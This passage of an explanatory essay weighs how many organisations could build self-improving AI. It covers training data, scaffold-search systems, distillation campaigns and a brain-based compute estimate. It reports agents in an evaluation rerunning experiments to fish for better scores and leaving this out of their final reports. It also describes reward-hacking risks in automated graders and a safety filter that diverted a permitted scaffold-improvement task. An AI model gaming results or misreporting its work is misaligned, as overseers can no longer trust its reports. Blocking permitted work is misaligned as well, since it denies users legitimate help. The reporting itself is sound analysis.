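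Millidge said he was drawing on experience rather than detailed evidence, and proposed testing the claim by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026 on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reported a small version of that experiment. It paired model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, while switching to the 2025 design cut it by a factor of 3.7. Making both changes cut it by a factor of about 15, well below the 44 that multiplying the two savings would give.

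If newcomers could never get the better data, falling costs would help them much less. In this experiment, newer designs alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.24 a year, compared with 1.57 for designs and data together. At those rates, a capability that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $520 million in three years with new designs alone, and about $260 million with better data as well.

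But anyone could download the data in the experiment, so a newcomer would have had the full saving. Millidge's example also comes from a company that was catching up. Data can be the main source of progress and still be available to newcomers, as published algorithms were.

The experiment's results may not hold at the frontier. GPT-5 probably took millions of times more compute than the largest runs in the experiment, and careful filtering may matter less for big models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. More importantly, many of the gains since 2024 have come from reinforcement learning, where the data consists largely of training environments that developers keep private. If Millidge's claim also holds for reinforcement learning, some of the efficiency gains in published trends will reach newcomers only when they buy or build similar environments. Cunningham and colleagues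 also cite an argument for the opposite view, that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the data they already have.

### Is self-improvement itself short of data?

Reed, who used to work at the research organisation GovAI, argues that models become good at what they can practise, and that for most work there is nothing to practise on. The internet is full of advice about negotiating, for example, but has few step-by-step records of actual negotiations. Learning more efficiently doesn't help when there is no data to learn from. Programming is the exception, because the work itself is text that programmers leave behind.

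Reed's essay is mainly about whether self-improving AI would quickly become superhuman at everything, which is more than a self-improvement loop requires. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into the loop. A company could therefore keep improving its AI without any records of negotiations, as long as it could fund the research.

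The shortage is much more serious for the loop if it extends to AI research, and Reed told Transformer that it does. Researchers have to design experiments, recognise promising ideas, coordinate dozens of projects and run enormous computing clusters. Much of this relies on what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which people can reveal only through practice, according to the newsletter Wyclif's Dust. Recording researchers at work might capture some of it. But Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, it would take months of recording before training could begin, and the first attempt would fail.

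Davidson thinks AI research is unusually easy to turn into data. An AI company has complete access to the work it wants its AI to learn. It can watch where the AI goes wrong, ask its own experts for demonstrations, write tests and build new environments. Many research tasks also have a result that a computer can score, such as how fast a training program runs. Running more experiments doesn't require more data, because each can reuse the same dataset.

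However, automatic scores can mislead. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, the family of programming tests that includes the one OpenAI dropped. A model that trains on such scores may learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing good work. A program's speed is also much easier to score than the decision to spend six months on one research direction.

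TasteVal gives each side some support. The models used experiments efficiently, which suggests that they can learn a good deal of research judgement from data that developers already have. But they seemed to do worse without a scoring rule, as one would expect if they had learned mostly from tasks with clear scores.

Davidson also concedes that there is little data showing good research judgement. If reinforcement learning keeps generalising poorly, developers may have to construct data for most parts of the research process, which could delay the automation of research significantly. Once AI does the research, nobody can give it better examples to copy if it already outperforms the best human experts, and it won't have millions of human-written explanations to learn from for any new method it invents.

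Davidson would be surprised if these two problems more than doubled the time an acceleration took, and doesn't expect them to stop it. If three successive steps would have taken 12 months, 8 months and just over 5, and each now takes 1.5 times as long, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, so progress still speeds up. But if that multiplier also grew by half at each step, from 1.5 to 2.25 to about 3.4, each step would take 18 months and progress would not speed up. Davidson's reason to expect the multiplier to shrink instead is that AI should get better at learning from few examples, but nobody has measured this for methods that an AI invented.

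On both Reed's and Davidson's views, an organisation that already does frontier research has a head start over an equally rich newcomer. If Reed is right, the missing data comes only from doing the work. Davidson's solution relies on watching a research organisation at work and having its experts on hand.

### Records of the research

A laboratory's records contain a great deal that its papers leave out, especially failures. Suppose a laboratory tests twenty ideas at $5 million each and finds two that work. Anyone with its records could test only those two, for $10 million. A newcomer with the same twenty ideas but no records might have to spend $100 million to find them.

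Records of AI agents doing research could be even more valuable. A human researcher leaves behind some code and a few notes, but software can log every command an agent runs, every result it gets, every change of plan and how the experiment turned out. Reed finds that most kinds of work lack this step-by-step record. A company could train its next model on the sequences that led to good results, and use those that led to bad results to teach it what to avoid.

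The amount of this data depends on how much research an organisation's agents do. A developer with 10,000 agents produces as many hours of records in a year as a newcomer with 100 agents would in a century. Many of those hours will be repetitive, so the advantage is less than a hundredfold. But some will cover experiments near the frontier that the newcomer can't afford to run even once.

New methods would make the records more exclusive. Today anyone's model can learn about the Transformer from public writing. If one company's AI invented a replacement and the company kept it secret, only that company's files would contain explanations and working examples. Davidson treats the lack of public writing about new methods as a disadvantage for the company that invents them, but it would be a much bigger disadvantage for everyone else, who would first have to discover that the method existed.

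There is good evidence that the leading companies keep records of their agents' research. Anthropic used detailed records of real research sessions to test its models' judgement, and OpenAI must be logging its agents' tasks to know how often people step in. There isn't good evidence that the companies train on these records, but a company that did would have little reason to announce it. Tencent's request for data on self-improving AI systems suggests that at least one developer would pay for similar data.

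Secrecy is not perfect. Researchers who change employers remember which ideas failed, and the very high pay that Meta offered in 2025 presumably bought some of that knowledge, though one researcher's memory is a poor substitute for millions of hours of logs. Vendors can also leak their clients' data. Huxiu reports that four terabytes of data leaked from Mercor, after which Meta suspended its work with the company.

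### Lasting barriers and ordinary costs

Public text keeps nobody out. Expert work and training environments have to be bought, and vendors need some months to find the experts and build the environments. An organisation that can pay $25 billion a year for research computing can afford both, so needing them rules out none of the three to eight organisations that could probably sustain an attempt. The expense matters more to a company with $1 billion in total, which might have to give up a tenth of its chips to buy a useful set of environments.

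Customer records are a barrier to some newcomers but not to most of the organisations that already have the chips. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all have products through which they can offer users a model. A government project may have no such product, but it doesn't need to sell anything, and research tasks probably matter more than customers' tasks for the narrow loop.

Research records are the kind of data most likely to be a lasting barrier, because no one sells them and a newcomer can't produce them quickly. For now they mostly protect companies that the cost of computing already protects, but they could start to keep newcomers out as that cost falls. A newcomer in 2029 might be able to afford the experiments that the leaders ran in 2026, but without the records it would have to repeat many of the failures as well as the successes, or use the models the leaders sell to recover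 some of what they had learned.

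## How far can a small team get by building on other companies' models?

Using a leading developer's model costs far less than repeating the research behind it. Anthropic's agents cost $22.50 an hour in the supervision experiment. At that rate, $1 million pays for about 44,000 hours of work, or five agents running around the clock for a year. A team of ten people can rent the same agents as a company of five thousand, but making the next model takes much more than agents.

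### Four starting points

| Starting point | What the team gets | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading an open-weight model | A model it can run, change and retrain without asking anyone | The training data, and the few months by which closed models lead |
| Paying for access to a closed model | The strongest model on sale | The weights, and any certainty that the seller will keep serving it |
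| Distillation | A model of its own with some of a stronger model's abilities | The methods that made the stronger model |
| Stolen weights | A copy of a model that its owner may not sell at all | The training data, the methods and the chips to run many copies |

A small team could get furthest by stealing a model's weights, because companies sometimes use stronger models internally than any they sell. But the team would need as many chips as the owner to run as many agents, and its model would match the owner's best only until the owner finished its next one.

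A team can run two kinds of loop from any of these starting points. In a scaffold loop, the model stays fixed while agents improve the software around it, such as its prompts, tools and memory. In a training loop, like those Anthropic and OpenAI are attempting, agents help produce the model that replaces them. Most of the "self-improving" systems that small teams have built are scaffold loops.

### An agent that rewrites its own scaffold

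The Gödel machine was a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Nobody can prove this for a realistic AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system starts with one simple programming agent, which consists of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files.

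1. The system picks a "parent" from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes that improvement into its own code, which produces a "child".
4. The system tries the child on ten programming tasks, then on 50 more if it can do the basics. The strongest children face 200.
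5. Any child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few children. If an agent solves a fraction *α* of its tasks and has *n* working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*).

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine children gets a weight of 0.050, while one that solves 20% and has no children gets 0.047. The system therefore tries neglected agents almost as often as successful ones it has already explored.

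After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, up from 20%. The run took two weeks and cost about $22,000. The agent had learned to view part of a file instead of the whole, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best one. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one feature changed. The second column of results is for Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

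| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |

The third row is the most useful for judging self-improvement. When the original agent made all the changes, and so got no better at making them, the score still rose by 19 points for about $10,000. Letting each agent modify itself raised the score by another 11 points and the cost by $12,000. Most of the gain therefore came from an ordinary search that kept the changes that worked.

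The discoveries don't always remain useful when a better model arrives. On SWE-bench they did, since the final scaffold raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19% to 59.5%. On Polyglot, the system had worked with OpenAI's o3-mini and raised its score from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 35.6% with the original scaffold and 36.8% with the improved one. Switching to the better model therefore raised the score more than the search had.

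The original system also could not change its procedure for proposing improvements. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too. On the same 50 Polyglot tasks, their system went from 14% to 34%, no better than its predecessor. It did better outside programming, scoring 0.71 at predicting which papers AI conferences would accept, against 0.63 for a hand-built reviewer. Some of what it learned about making improvements also carried over to grading mathematics. But the model and the tests stayed fixed throughout, and *Hyperagents* does not claim to have shown improvement that accelerates itself.

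The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other search methods, both of which change the scaffold but not the model. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses parents by how well their descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent builds new tools for itself while it works on a task.

### The $50 improvement that cost $680

A more recent result looks much cheaper. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on Phil Schmid's website, an agent raised the score of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, from 69 to 79 of 89 tasks. The agent worked for 17 hours and used about $50 of computing.

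The figures come from *Recursive Self Improvement for Coding Agents*, a post by Cline, the company whose scaffold the agent improved. The $50 (exactly $49.80) paid only for the last test run. The whole campaign used a billion tokens and cost about $680. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read the failures, wrote the fixes and ran the tests, so Kimi K3 did not improve itself. An engineer pressed "continue" when GPT-5.6 Sol stopped by accident.

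Cline also lists the failures the agent repaired, which affected ten tasks, the same number as the total gain. Five tasks had failed because the company serving Kimi K3 was overloaded and Cline's software didn't retry after the first refusal. Two had failed because the software misidentified the agent's waiting as an endless loop and shut the agent down. In two more, the agent had accidentally ended its own program while trying to stop another one. The last had failed because a bug made the software quit after 7.6 seconds, before it had called the model.

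Kimi K3 could therefore already do this work, but the faulty scaffold had lowered its score. Half of the gain might have appeared without any repairs if the provider had been less busy. The result is still useful to Cline, whose staff had needed a couple of weeks to make a similar improvement in January. But a team can fix each of these bugs only once, and Moonshot's own scaffold had already scored 88.3%, almost the same as Cline's final 88.8%. A third company, Backboard, solved 81 tasks for $28.72. *We Scored 91% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 With Kimi*, its report on the result, warns that Kimi's score varies noticeably between runs.

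Larger gains are possible when the starting scaffold is very simple. *Same Weights, Better Agent*, from Engineer's Codex, describes Self-Harness, a system in which a model studies its own failures, proposes small edits to its scaffold and keeps those that pass a regression test. With Self-Harness, the score of MiniMax's M2.5 rose from 40.5% to 61.9% on tasks it had not practised on. M2.5 had no help from a stronger model, so a team could do this without paying a leading developer.

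A small team is still limited by the model it builds on. The Terminal-Bench team ran several models on the harder Terminal-Bench 3.0 using the same scaffold, Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude Fable 5 solved 33.8% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 14.6%, and Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 solved 5.1%. Anthropic designed the scaffold for its own models, which probably lowered GLM-5.2's score, but the kind of repair that let Kimi K3 solve ten tasks it had failed is unlikely to close the almost sevenfold gap between GLM-5.2 and Claude Fable 5.

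Measured scaffold gains can also overstate the real improvement, because an agent that tunes its scaffold against visible tasks may learn quirks of those tasks or exploit a fault in the scoring. HarnessOpt-Bench, a test described in the essay on Schmid's website, guards against this by scoring each new scaffold on hidden tasks. Across 111 runs with five models and four kinds of task, the results varied sharply. So a small team can't count on a large gain, and it needs good hidden tasks to know whether it has achieved one.

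### From the scaffold to the training run

Scaffold work can keep producing gains only if some of those gains are trained into the model. The simplest way is to use records of finished tasks. A better scaffold lets an agent complete tasks it used to fail, and a developer can train the next model on the successful attempts so that it depends less on the scaffold. Agents then improve the scaffold again, starting from a stronger model. Schmid's website mentions two experimental systems that combine these steps. One of them edits its scaffold partly to produce better training records.

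Agents can also work on the training program directly. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, which gives an agent one chip, one file of training code and one number to improve. The agent changes the code, trains a small language model for five minutes and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. On Karpathy's project nanochat, the agent ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 changes that also helped larger models. Together they cut the time needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

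Any small team could afford this. The published version runs about twelve experiments an hour, so 700 experiments would take two and a half days and about $117 of chip time at $2 an hour, plus the cost of the agent. Six campaigns, each as productive as the first, would halve the training time. But each would need to find about 20 more changes that worked in a program that earlier campaigns had already improved.

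Autoresearch also falls short of self-improvement, because the agent is a frontier model that somebody else trained and the model it improves is far too weak to do research. However good the training code becomes, the next round depends on the same agent. To make the system self-improving, the team would have to train a model at least as good as the agent, which would require a budget like those of the leading developers.

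Karpathy proposes having many agents tune small models together and promote the best ideas to "increasingly larger scales", which he considers "just engineering" (Fortune, 2026). The engineering may well be manageable, but the cost of each test rises quickly with scale. OpenRSI, an academic project that is building a benchmark for AI research agents, lists a task in which agents improve the pretraining of models with up to 2.5 billion parameters. One attempt takes 18,432 hours on an H100, or about $37,000 at $2 an hour. An attempt at another task, on the reinforcement learning of a 122-billion-parameter model, takes 20,864 hours and would cost about $42,000. Each attempt costs more than the whole 80-round run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, even though both tasks use models far smaller than frontier models.

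A large company already has the expensive part of this loop. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which searches for better programs in a similar way, made a piece of code used to train Gemini 23% faster. Google was going to train Gemini anyway, so the improvement saved money immediately. A small team that found the same improvement would have no training run of comparable size to apply it to.

### Can rented agents invent anything?

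A small team might avoid some of this expense if its agents could find better methods than the leaders have. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test Epoch AI built to see whether current models can do that. Epoch AI chose a recent paper that the models had never seen, on SDPO, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It then asked agents to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing method, and compared their gains with those of SDPO. The agents had no internet access and had to do everything themselves, from the idea to the final analysis.

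Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 chip-hours, worth roughly $6,000 at $2 an hour. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Sol's reached 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Sol's technique was compared with SDPO at similar training times, leaving out gains that came from outside the rules. The remaining improvement seems to have come from older methods that Sol had already learned.

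Both models made their results look better than they were. They reran almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and Fable 5's own notes described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. This is a serious problem for a small team, because agents save it the most money when nobody has to check their work, and here an expert would have had to check everything.

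Knowing the published method wasn't enough for the agents to match its results either. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. The agents were therefore weak at carrying out new ideas as well as at having them. This makes it less likely that a small team can keep up with the field just by handing published papers to agents.

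InnovationEval covers one technique and a handful of models, so its exact percentages don't mean much, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* used a different design and found a similar pattern. It gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and the papers' own authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions. A few excellent researchers with rented agents could therefore do much more work than before, but a team that needs the agents to supply the ideas would struggle.

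This could change quickly. Owen and Bye think the models did far better than models from a year earlier would have. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded from METR's evaluations that models' capabilities relevant to AI R&D were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). But if agents do learn to invent methods, the leaders can run thousands for every one a small team can afford.

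### Training on a leader's answers

A follower that wants its own model can shorten the work through distillation. It sends many prompts to a stronger model, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model can also write practice tasks or grade the follower's model's answers during reinforcement learning. The follower still has to pretrain or download a model, so distillation mainly replaces the later, more specialised part of training.

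Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged | What it was allegedly after |
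|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and the use of Claude as a grader |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, programming, control of a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by agents, tool use |

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, payment patterns and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

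In June Anthropic told American senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). By September it was accusing seven Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude and put one Alibaba operation at 151 million exchanges, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

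Anthropic's February post contains no response from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that outside researchers have disputed a related American claim, that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distillation. They pointed to a lack of evidence, and some credited the model's technical innovations. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these companies and campaigns for the export controls that restrict their chips. Its account data may be good evidence that the copying took place, but it is much weaker evidence for Anthropic's further claim that Chinese progress depends on the copying "in significant part". Establishing that claim would require knowing how the models would have turned out without Claude's answers.

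### How much does distillation save?

Transformer reports that training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, can multiply a smaller company's computing power severalfold. The claim is vague but plausible, since GPT-5 used eleven times as much training compute as the similarly capable Kimi K2.5. If efficiency tripled every year, the six months between the two models would explain a factor of 1.7. Distillation could explain some of the remaining factor of about 6.6, though the estimate of GPT-5's compute is uncertain.

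The saving on data may be even larger. If each of the 13 million exchanges Anthropic attributes to MiniMax cost 50 cents, a hypothetical price, the total would be $6.5 million. Paying experts $300 an hour to spend ten minutes on each answer would cost $650 million, more than four times MiniMax's annual research computing budget.

Followers remain far behind the leaders even under a generous estimate of how much distillation helps. If distillation made MiniMax's $141 million worth three to five times as much, the company would have the equivalent of $420 million to $700 million. OpenAI spent at least seven times that on research computing in 2024, and the leaders have since increased their spending to roughly $25 billion a year. Distillation can bring a company with MiniMax's budget close to the leaders' latest products, but the company still can't afford the experiments needed to go beyond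 them.

### Can a follower overtake the model it learns from?

A follower that trains on a stronger model's answers may still be able to surpass that model. Suppose the stronger model solves a certain kind of programming task 40% of the time. If its attempts are independent, ten tries will include at least one success 99% of the time. A follower that can test the programs can train on only the successful ones, and its model may then succeed more often than the original. It can also combine the strengths of several companies' models. And if it uses the stronger model only to write tasks or grade answers, its own model can find solutions that the stronger one would not have produced.

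However, the leader can do all of this too, with more chips and with models it has not released. It also has more efficient algorithms, which its models' answers don't reveal. In a video for investors that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) transcribed, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown calls the company's gains in algorithmic efficiency "compute multipliers". A team that distils the finished model gets some of its abilities but not these gains, so it needs more compute than the leader to do the same further training.

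A follower that depends entirely on distillation also can't get ahead of the leader, because it has to wait for the leader to release a model, collect the answers, train on them and release the result. If this takes three months, the follower will always be at least three months behind. MiniMax's alleged rush to the new Claude fits that pattern. To overtake the leader, a follower must at some point make its own discoveries faster than the leader does. Distillation could help it reach that point with money left over. But no developer of open-weight models has passed the closed leaders, and the best was about three months behind in December 2026.

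Building on other companies' models affects the count of organisations that could build self-improving AI. A small team can start an attempt for a few hundred dollars by renting agents or training on their answers. But each new round depends on the leading company making a better model and letting others use it, so the small team's loop would stop advancing if that company stopped selling access.

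### When the seller objects

Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and the company doesn't sell Claude commercially in China. In June 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 and, in the model's safety document, which Willison quotes, announced new limits on requests about frontier language model development, such as building pretraining systems or designing AI chips. Anthropic said it introduced the limits because recent models can speed up their own development. It estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

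Researchers objected most to the secrecy. When a request triggered Fable 5's other safeguards, an older model would visibly take over. With these safeguards, Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would alter the prompt or the model's internal workings to make its help less effective, without telling the user. Willison disliked the idea of a model silently making its answers worse to slow research that conflicts with Anthropic's goals. A customer whose experiment failed would have no way of knowing whether the cause was a bad idea or weakened help from the model.

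The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected to Anthropic's choice of who could use the model freely. He argued that a company that wants to slow down recursive self-improvement should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it, so that the frontier stands still while others catch up. Anthropic had done the opposite, which would keep the frontier moving and concentrate power in one company. But Howard's plan assumes that the others would stop once they had caught up, and Anthropic could reply that the limits were meant for those most willing to break its rules.

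Willison reports that Anthropic walked back the policy after widespread anger among researchers. Its visible filters could still hinder a small team. Cline first tried to run its Kimi K3 campaign with Fable 5, but a safety filter kept switching the work to the older Claude Opus 4.8, although the task was only to improve a scaffold. Cline used GPT-5.6 Sol instead. As long as one leading company sells what another refuses to, limits like these mostly affect which company a small team buys from. If every seller refused, the team could still download an open-weight model, though it would be a few months further behind.

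## Could a different kind of AI make large computing budgets unnecessary?

The limits on small teams described so far depend on AI still consisting of large language models. If some other way of learning needed far less computing, a small team with one great insight could build self-improving AI, as Yudkowsky imagined in 2008.

*Foom & Doom 1* (2025), by Steven Byrnes, makes the fullest recent case that a different kind of AI could make large computing budgets unnecessary. Byrnes is an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns. He expects a small group to build superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He thinks neither the group nor anyone who copied it would need much money.

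### From one brain design to tens of thousands of developers

Byrnes regards the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as the main source of human intelligence. It consists of about 100 million similar units and begins life as a more or less blank learning system. The instructions for building the whole brain fit in a fairly small genome, and they changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet this same brain design let humans invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that a fairly simple learning method can do all of this, and that nobody has discovered it yet.

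Byrnes's second premise is that language models lack this method. They get most of their ability by imitating human text, which takes them quickly to the edge of human knowledge but gives them no clear way past it. People have founded companies and grown them to $1 billion a year in revenue without help from any other intelligent being. Byrnes thinks language models will never do this, however much practice, software or extra training developers give them. He states this as a belief and doesn't argue for it in the essay, although the rest of his argument depends on it.

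The third premise is that training would cost little. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a system with human-level abilities from scratch. He also expects training to take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22 FLOP. In practice, he thinks researchers would use something like ten H100 chips for a couple of weeks, which would cost about $6,700 at $2 per chip-hour.

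Fourth, Byrnes thinks very little research, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, separates the first version that does anything impressive from superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models automate AI research, the same gap takes millions of person-years of work. Byrnes compares the new method to AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled person takes a lot of work, but taking it well beyond that level takes little more. Developers could also make the system larger and faster, or copy it. If they got stuck, they could consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers whose details would by then make sense.

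Byrnes concludes that tens of thousands of actors will probably be able to train a superintelligence once people know the method. That is thousands of times the estimated three to eight organisations that could sustain an attempt with today's methods. But if the first group to find the method keeps it secret, only that group will be able to use it.

The argument does not depend on recursive self-improvement. Byrnes thinks that by the time such an AI is excellent at AI research, it will be excellent at everything else too, so self-improvement would only shorten an already short period. Anyone who had such a system could still use it to develop its successor, so a count of who could build self-improving AI should include those tens of thousands.

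### From synapses to a graphics card

The cost estimate comes from an earlier post by Byrnes, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He takes the brain's computation as an upper bound on what an equally capable AI would need. He estimates that computation by multiplying the number of synapses (the connections between neurons), the number of signals each one carries per second, and the number of operations a computer would need to reproduce the effect of one signal.

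The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimates in a report that the human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that each handles 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and that each signal takes 1 to 100 operations to process. Multiplied together, these give a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Byrnes prefers the lower figure for synapses and thinks one operation per signal is enough, which narrows the range to 10^13 to 10^14. He puts the speed of an Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card, at 8.3 × 10^13 operations a second.

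Byrnes thinks the true requirement is much lower, because a computer could run the brain's method of learning directly instead of imitating neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication takes vastly more. Byrnes divides the estimate by perhaps 100 to account for this, a number he admits he doesn't justify. In January 2023 he gave a 75% chance that, after a few years of work on efficiency, one gaming PC could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed.

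Memory is a weaker part of the estimate. Byrnes originally thought an adult brain stored no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit in the 16 gigabytes he assumed for the machine. In 2024, after a reader reminded him of people who have memorised thousands of books, he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes. He kept his overall conclusion, but a system near the new limit would not fit in 16 gigabytes. The researcher Jacob Cannell thinks training would take about 1,000 graphics chips, mainly because of memory. At $2 an hour each, a thousand H100s cost $17.5 million a year, which is too much for hobbyists but which a great many companies could afford.

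All of this concerns running the system. On training, Byrnes points out that a newborn takes about 20 years to become a competent engineer, which is about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work. At 10^14 operations a second, 20 years comes to 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

A single RTX 4090 at full speed would take about 24 years to do that much arithmetic. Byrnes expects training to run at least a hundred times faster than human learning, because chips are fast, copies can learn in parallel and people waste a lot of their time. But parallel copies on one card share its speed. To finish in a year on that card, the developer would have to cut the arithmetic about 24-fold, and finishing in two weeks on ten H100s would require a similar cut. The gaming-card claim therefore depends heavily on savings like the unexplained factor of 100.

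### What a few powers of ten do to the price

In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, one commenter estimated that a human lifetime of computation takes perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. The pricing formula used earlier for GPT-4o gives about $670,000 at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, so $200,000 is on the low side. But a threefold error in the price matters little compared with the uncertainty about how much computation the brain does.

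The next table converts several estimates into costs at the commenter's rate. The last column assumes that the final run uses a tenth of the research computing, as it did at OpenAI in 2024.

| Assumption | Training compute | Cost of the run | Cost with experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's low values, for 20 years | 6 × 10^21 FLOP | $4,000 | $42,000 |
| Byrnes's upper bound, for 20 years | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | $42,000 | $420,000 |
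| The commenter's human lifetime | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | $200,000 | $2 million |
| Carlsmith's high values, for 20 years | 6 × 10^25 FLOP | $42 million | $420 million |
| Byrnes's upper bound, but with training as costly relative to use as in language models | 9 × 10^29 FLOP | $630 billion | $6.3 trillion |

A keen amateur could pay for the whole programme in the first row, and a university group or small start-up could afford the second or third. The fourth costs more than MiniMax and Z.ai together disclosed spending on research computing in a year, so only large companies and governments would be able to afford it. All four rows are based on the assumption that the brain is a fair guide to how much computing AI needs. They differ mainly in the amount of arithmetic assumed per synapse.

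Nobody could afford the compute in the table's last row, which assumes that training takes 300 million times as much compute as a year of use. Byrnes cites an estimate by the writer Holden Karnofsky that this ratio might be several hundred million for a language model, compared with 20 for a person. Byrnes has no great explanation for the difference but suspects that different algorithms behave differently. He may be right, but then a new method would make large computing budgets unnecessary only if it resembled a brain in how much it has to learn, as well as in what it can do afterwards.

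### Why has nobody found it?

Companies have spent enormous sums looking for better AI, and an idea this valuable rarely goes unnoticed. Byrnes concedes that exceptions are rare but offers a few, such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. The suitcase is a poor comparison, since no industry spent billions of dollars a year trying to improve luggage. A better reply is that the cortex shows there is something left to find. Byrnes says people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to explain it and still have dozens of conflicting theories.

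One commenter doubted that the cortex holds any such secret. Several rivals to the Transformer, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, have matched it without getting far ahead, which suggests that most gains come from scale and that design matters less. The same commenter quoted Beren Millidge, who has worked in neuroscience as well as AI, as saying that machine-learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Another commenter replied that these designs might all be limited by the overall approach they share. That is reasonable, because changing the network while keeping the same kind of training tests only a small part of what Byrnes wants to replace. Still, these results give no evidence that a method needing much less compute exists.

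The lifetime figures leave out **evolution**. A baby starts with a brain shaped by hundreds of millions of years of selection, which on one view resembles a learning method that has already trained on millions of lifetimes. Byrnes accepts that evolution tuned some details, such as how different regions connect, but thinks a small team could settle them by trial and error. If each trial needed a full run at $42,000, a thousand trials would cost $42 million, though Byrnes would presumably expect most trials to be much smaller.

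A related objection is that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful on its own. The brain might therefore combine something like 20 separate innovations, and a developer who had found five would have a working but mediocre AI and a lot of research still to do. Byrnes answers that a system with only some of the parts would do only things that language models can already do, so it wouldn't impress anyone. By the time it did, its developers would have nearly finished. This makes the estimate of 0 to 30 person-years easier to believe, but partly because it places most of the work before the count begins. An organisation that wants to be first still has to pay for that work.

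### The first version may need a data centre

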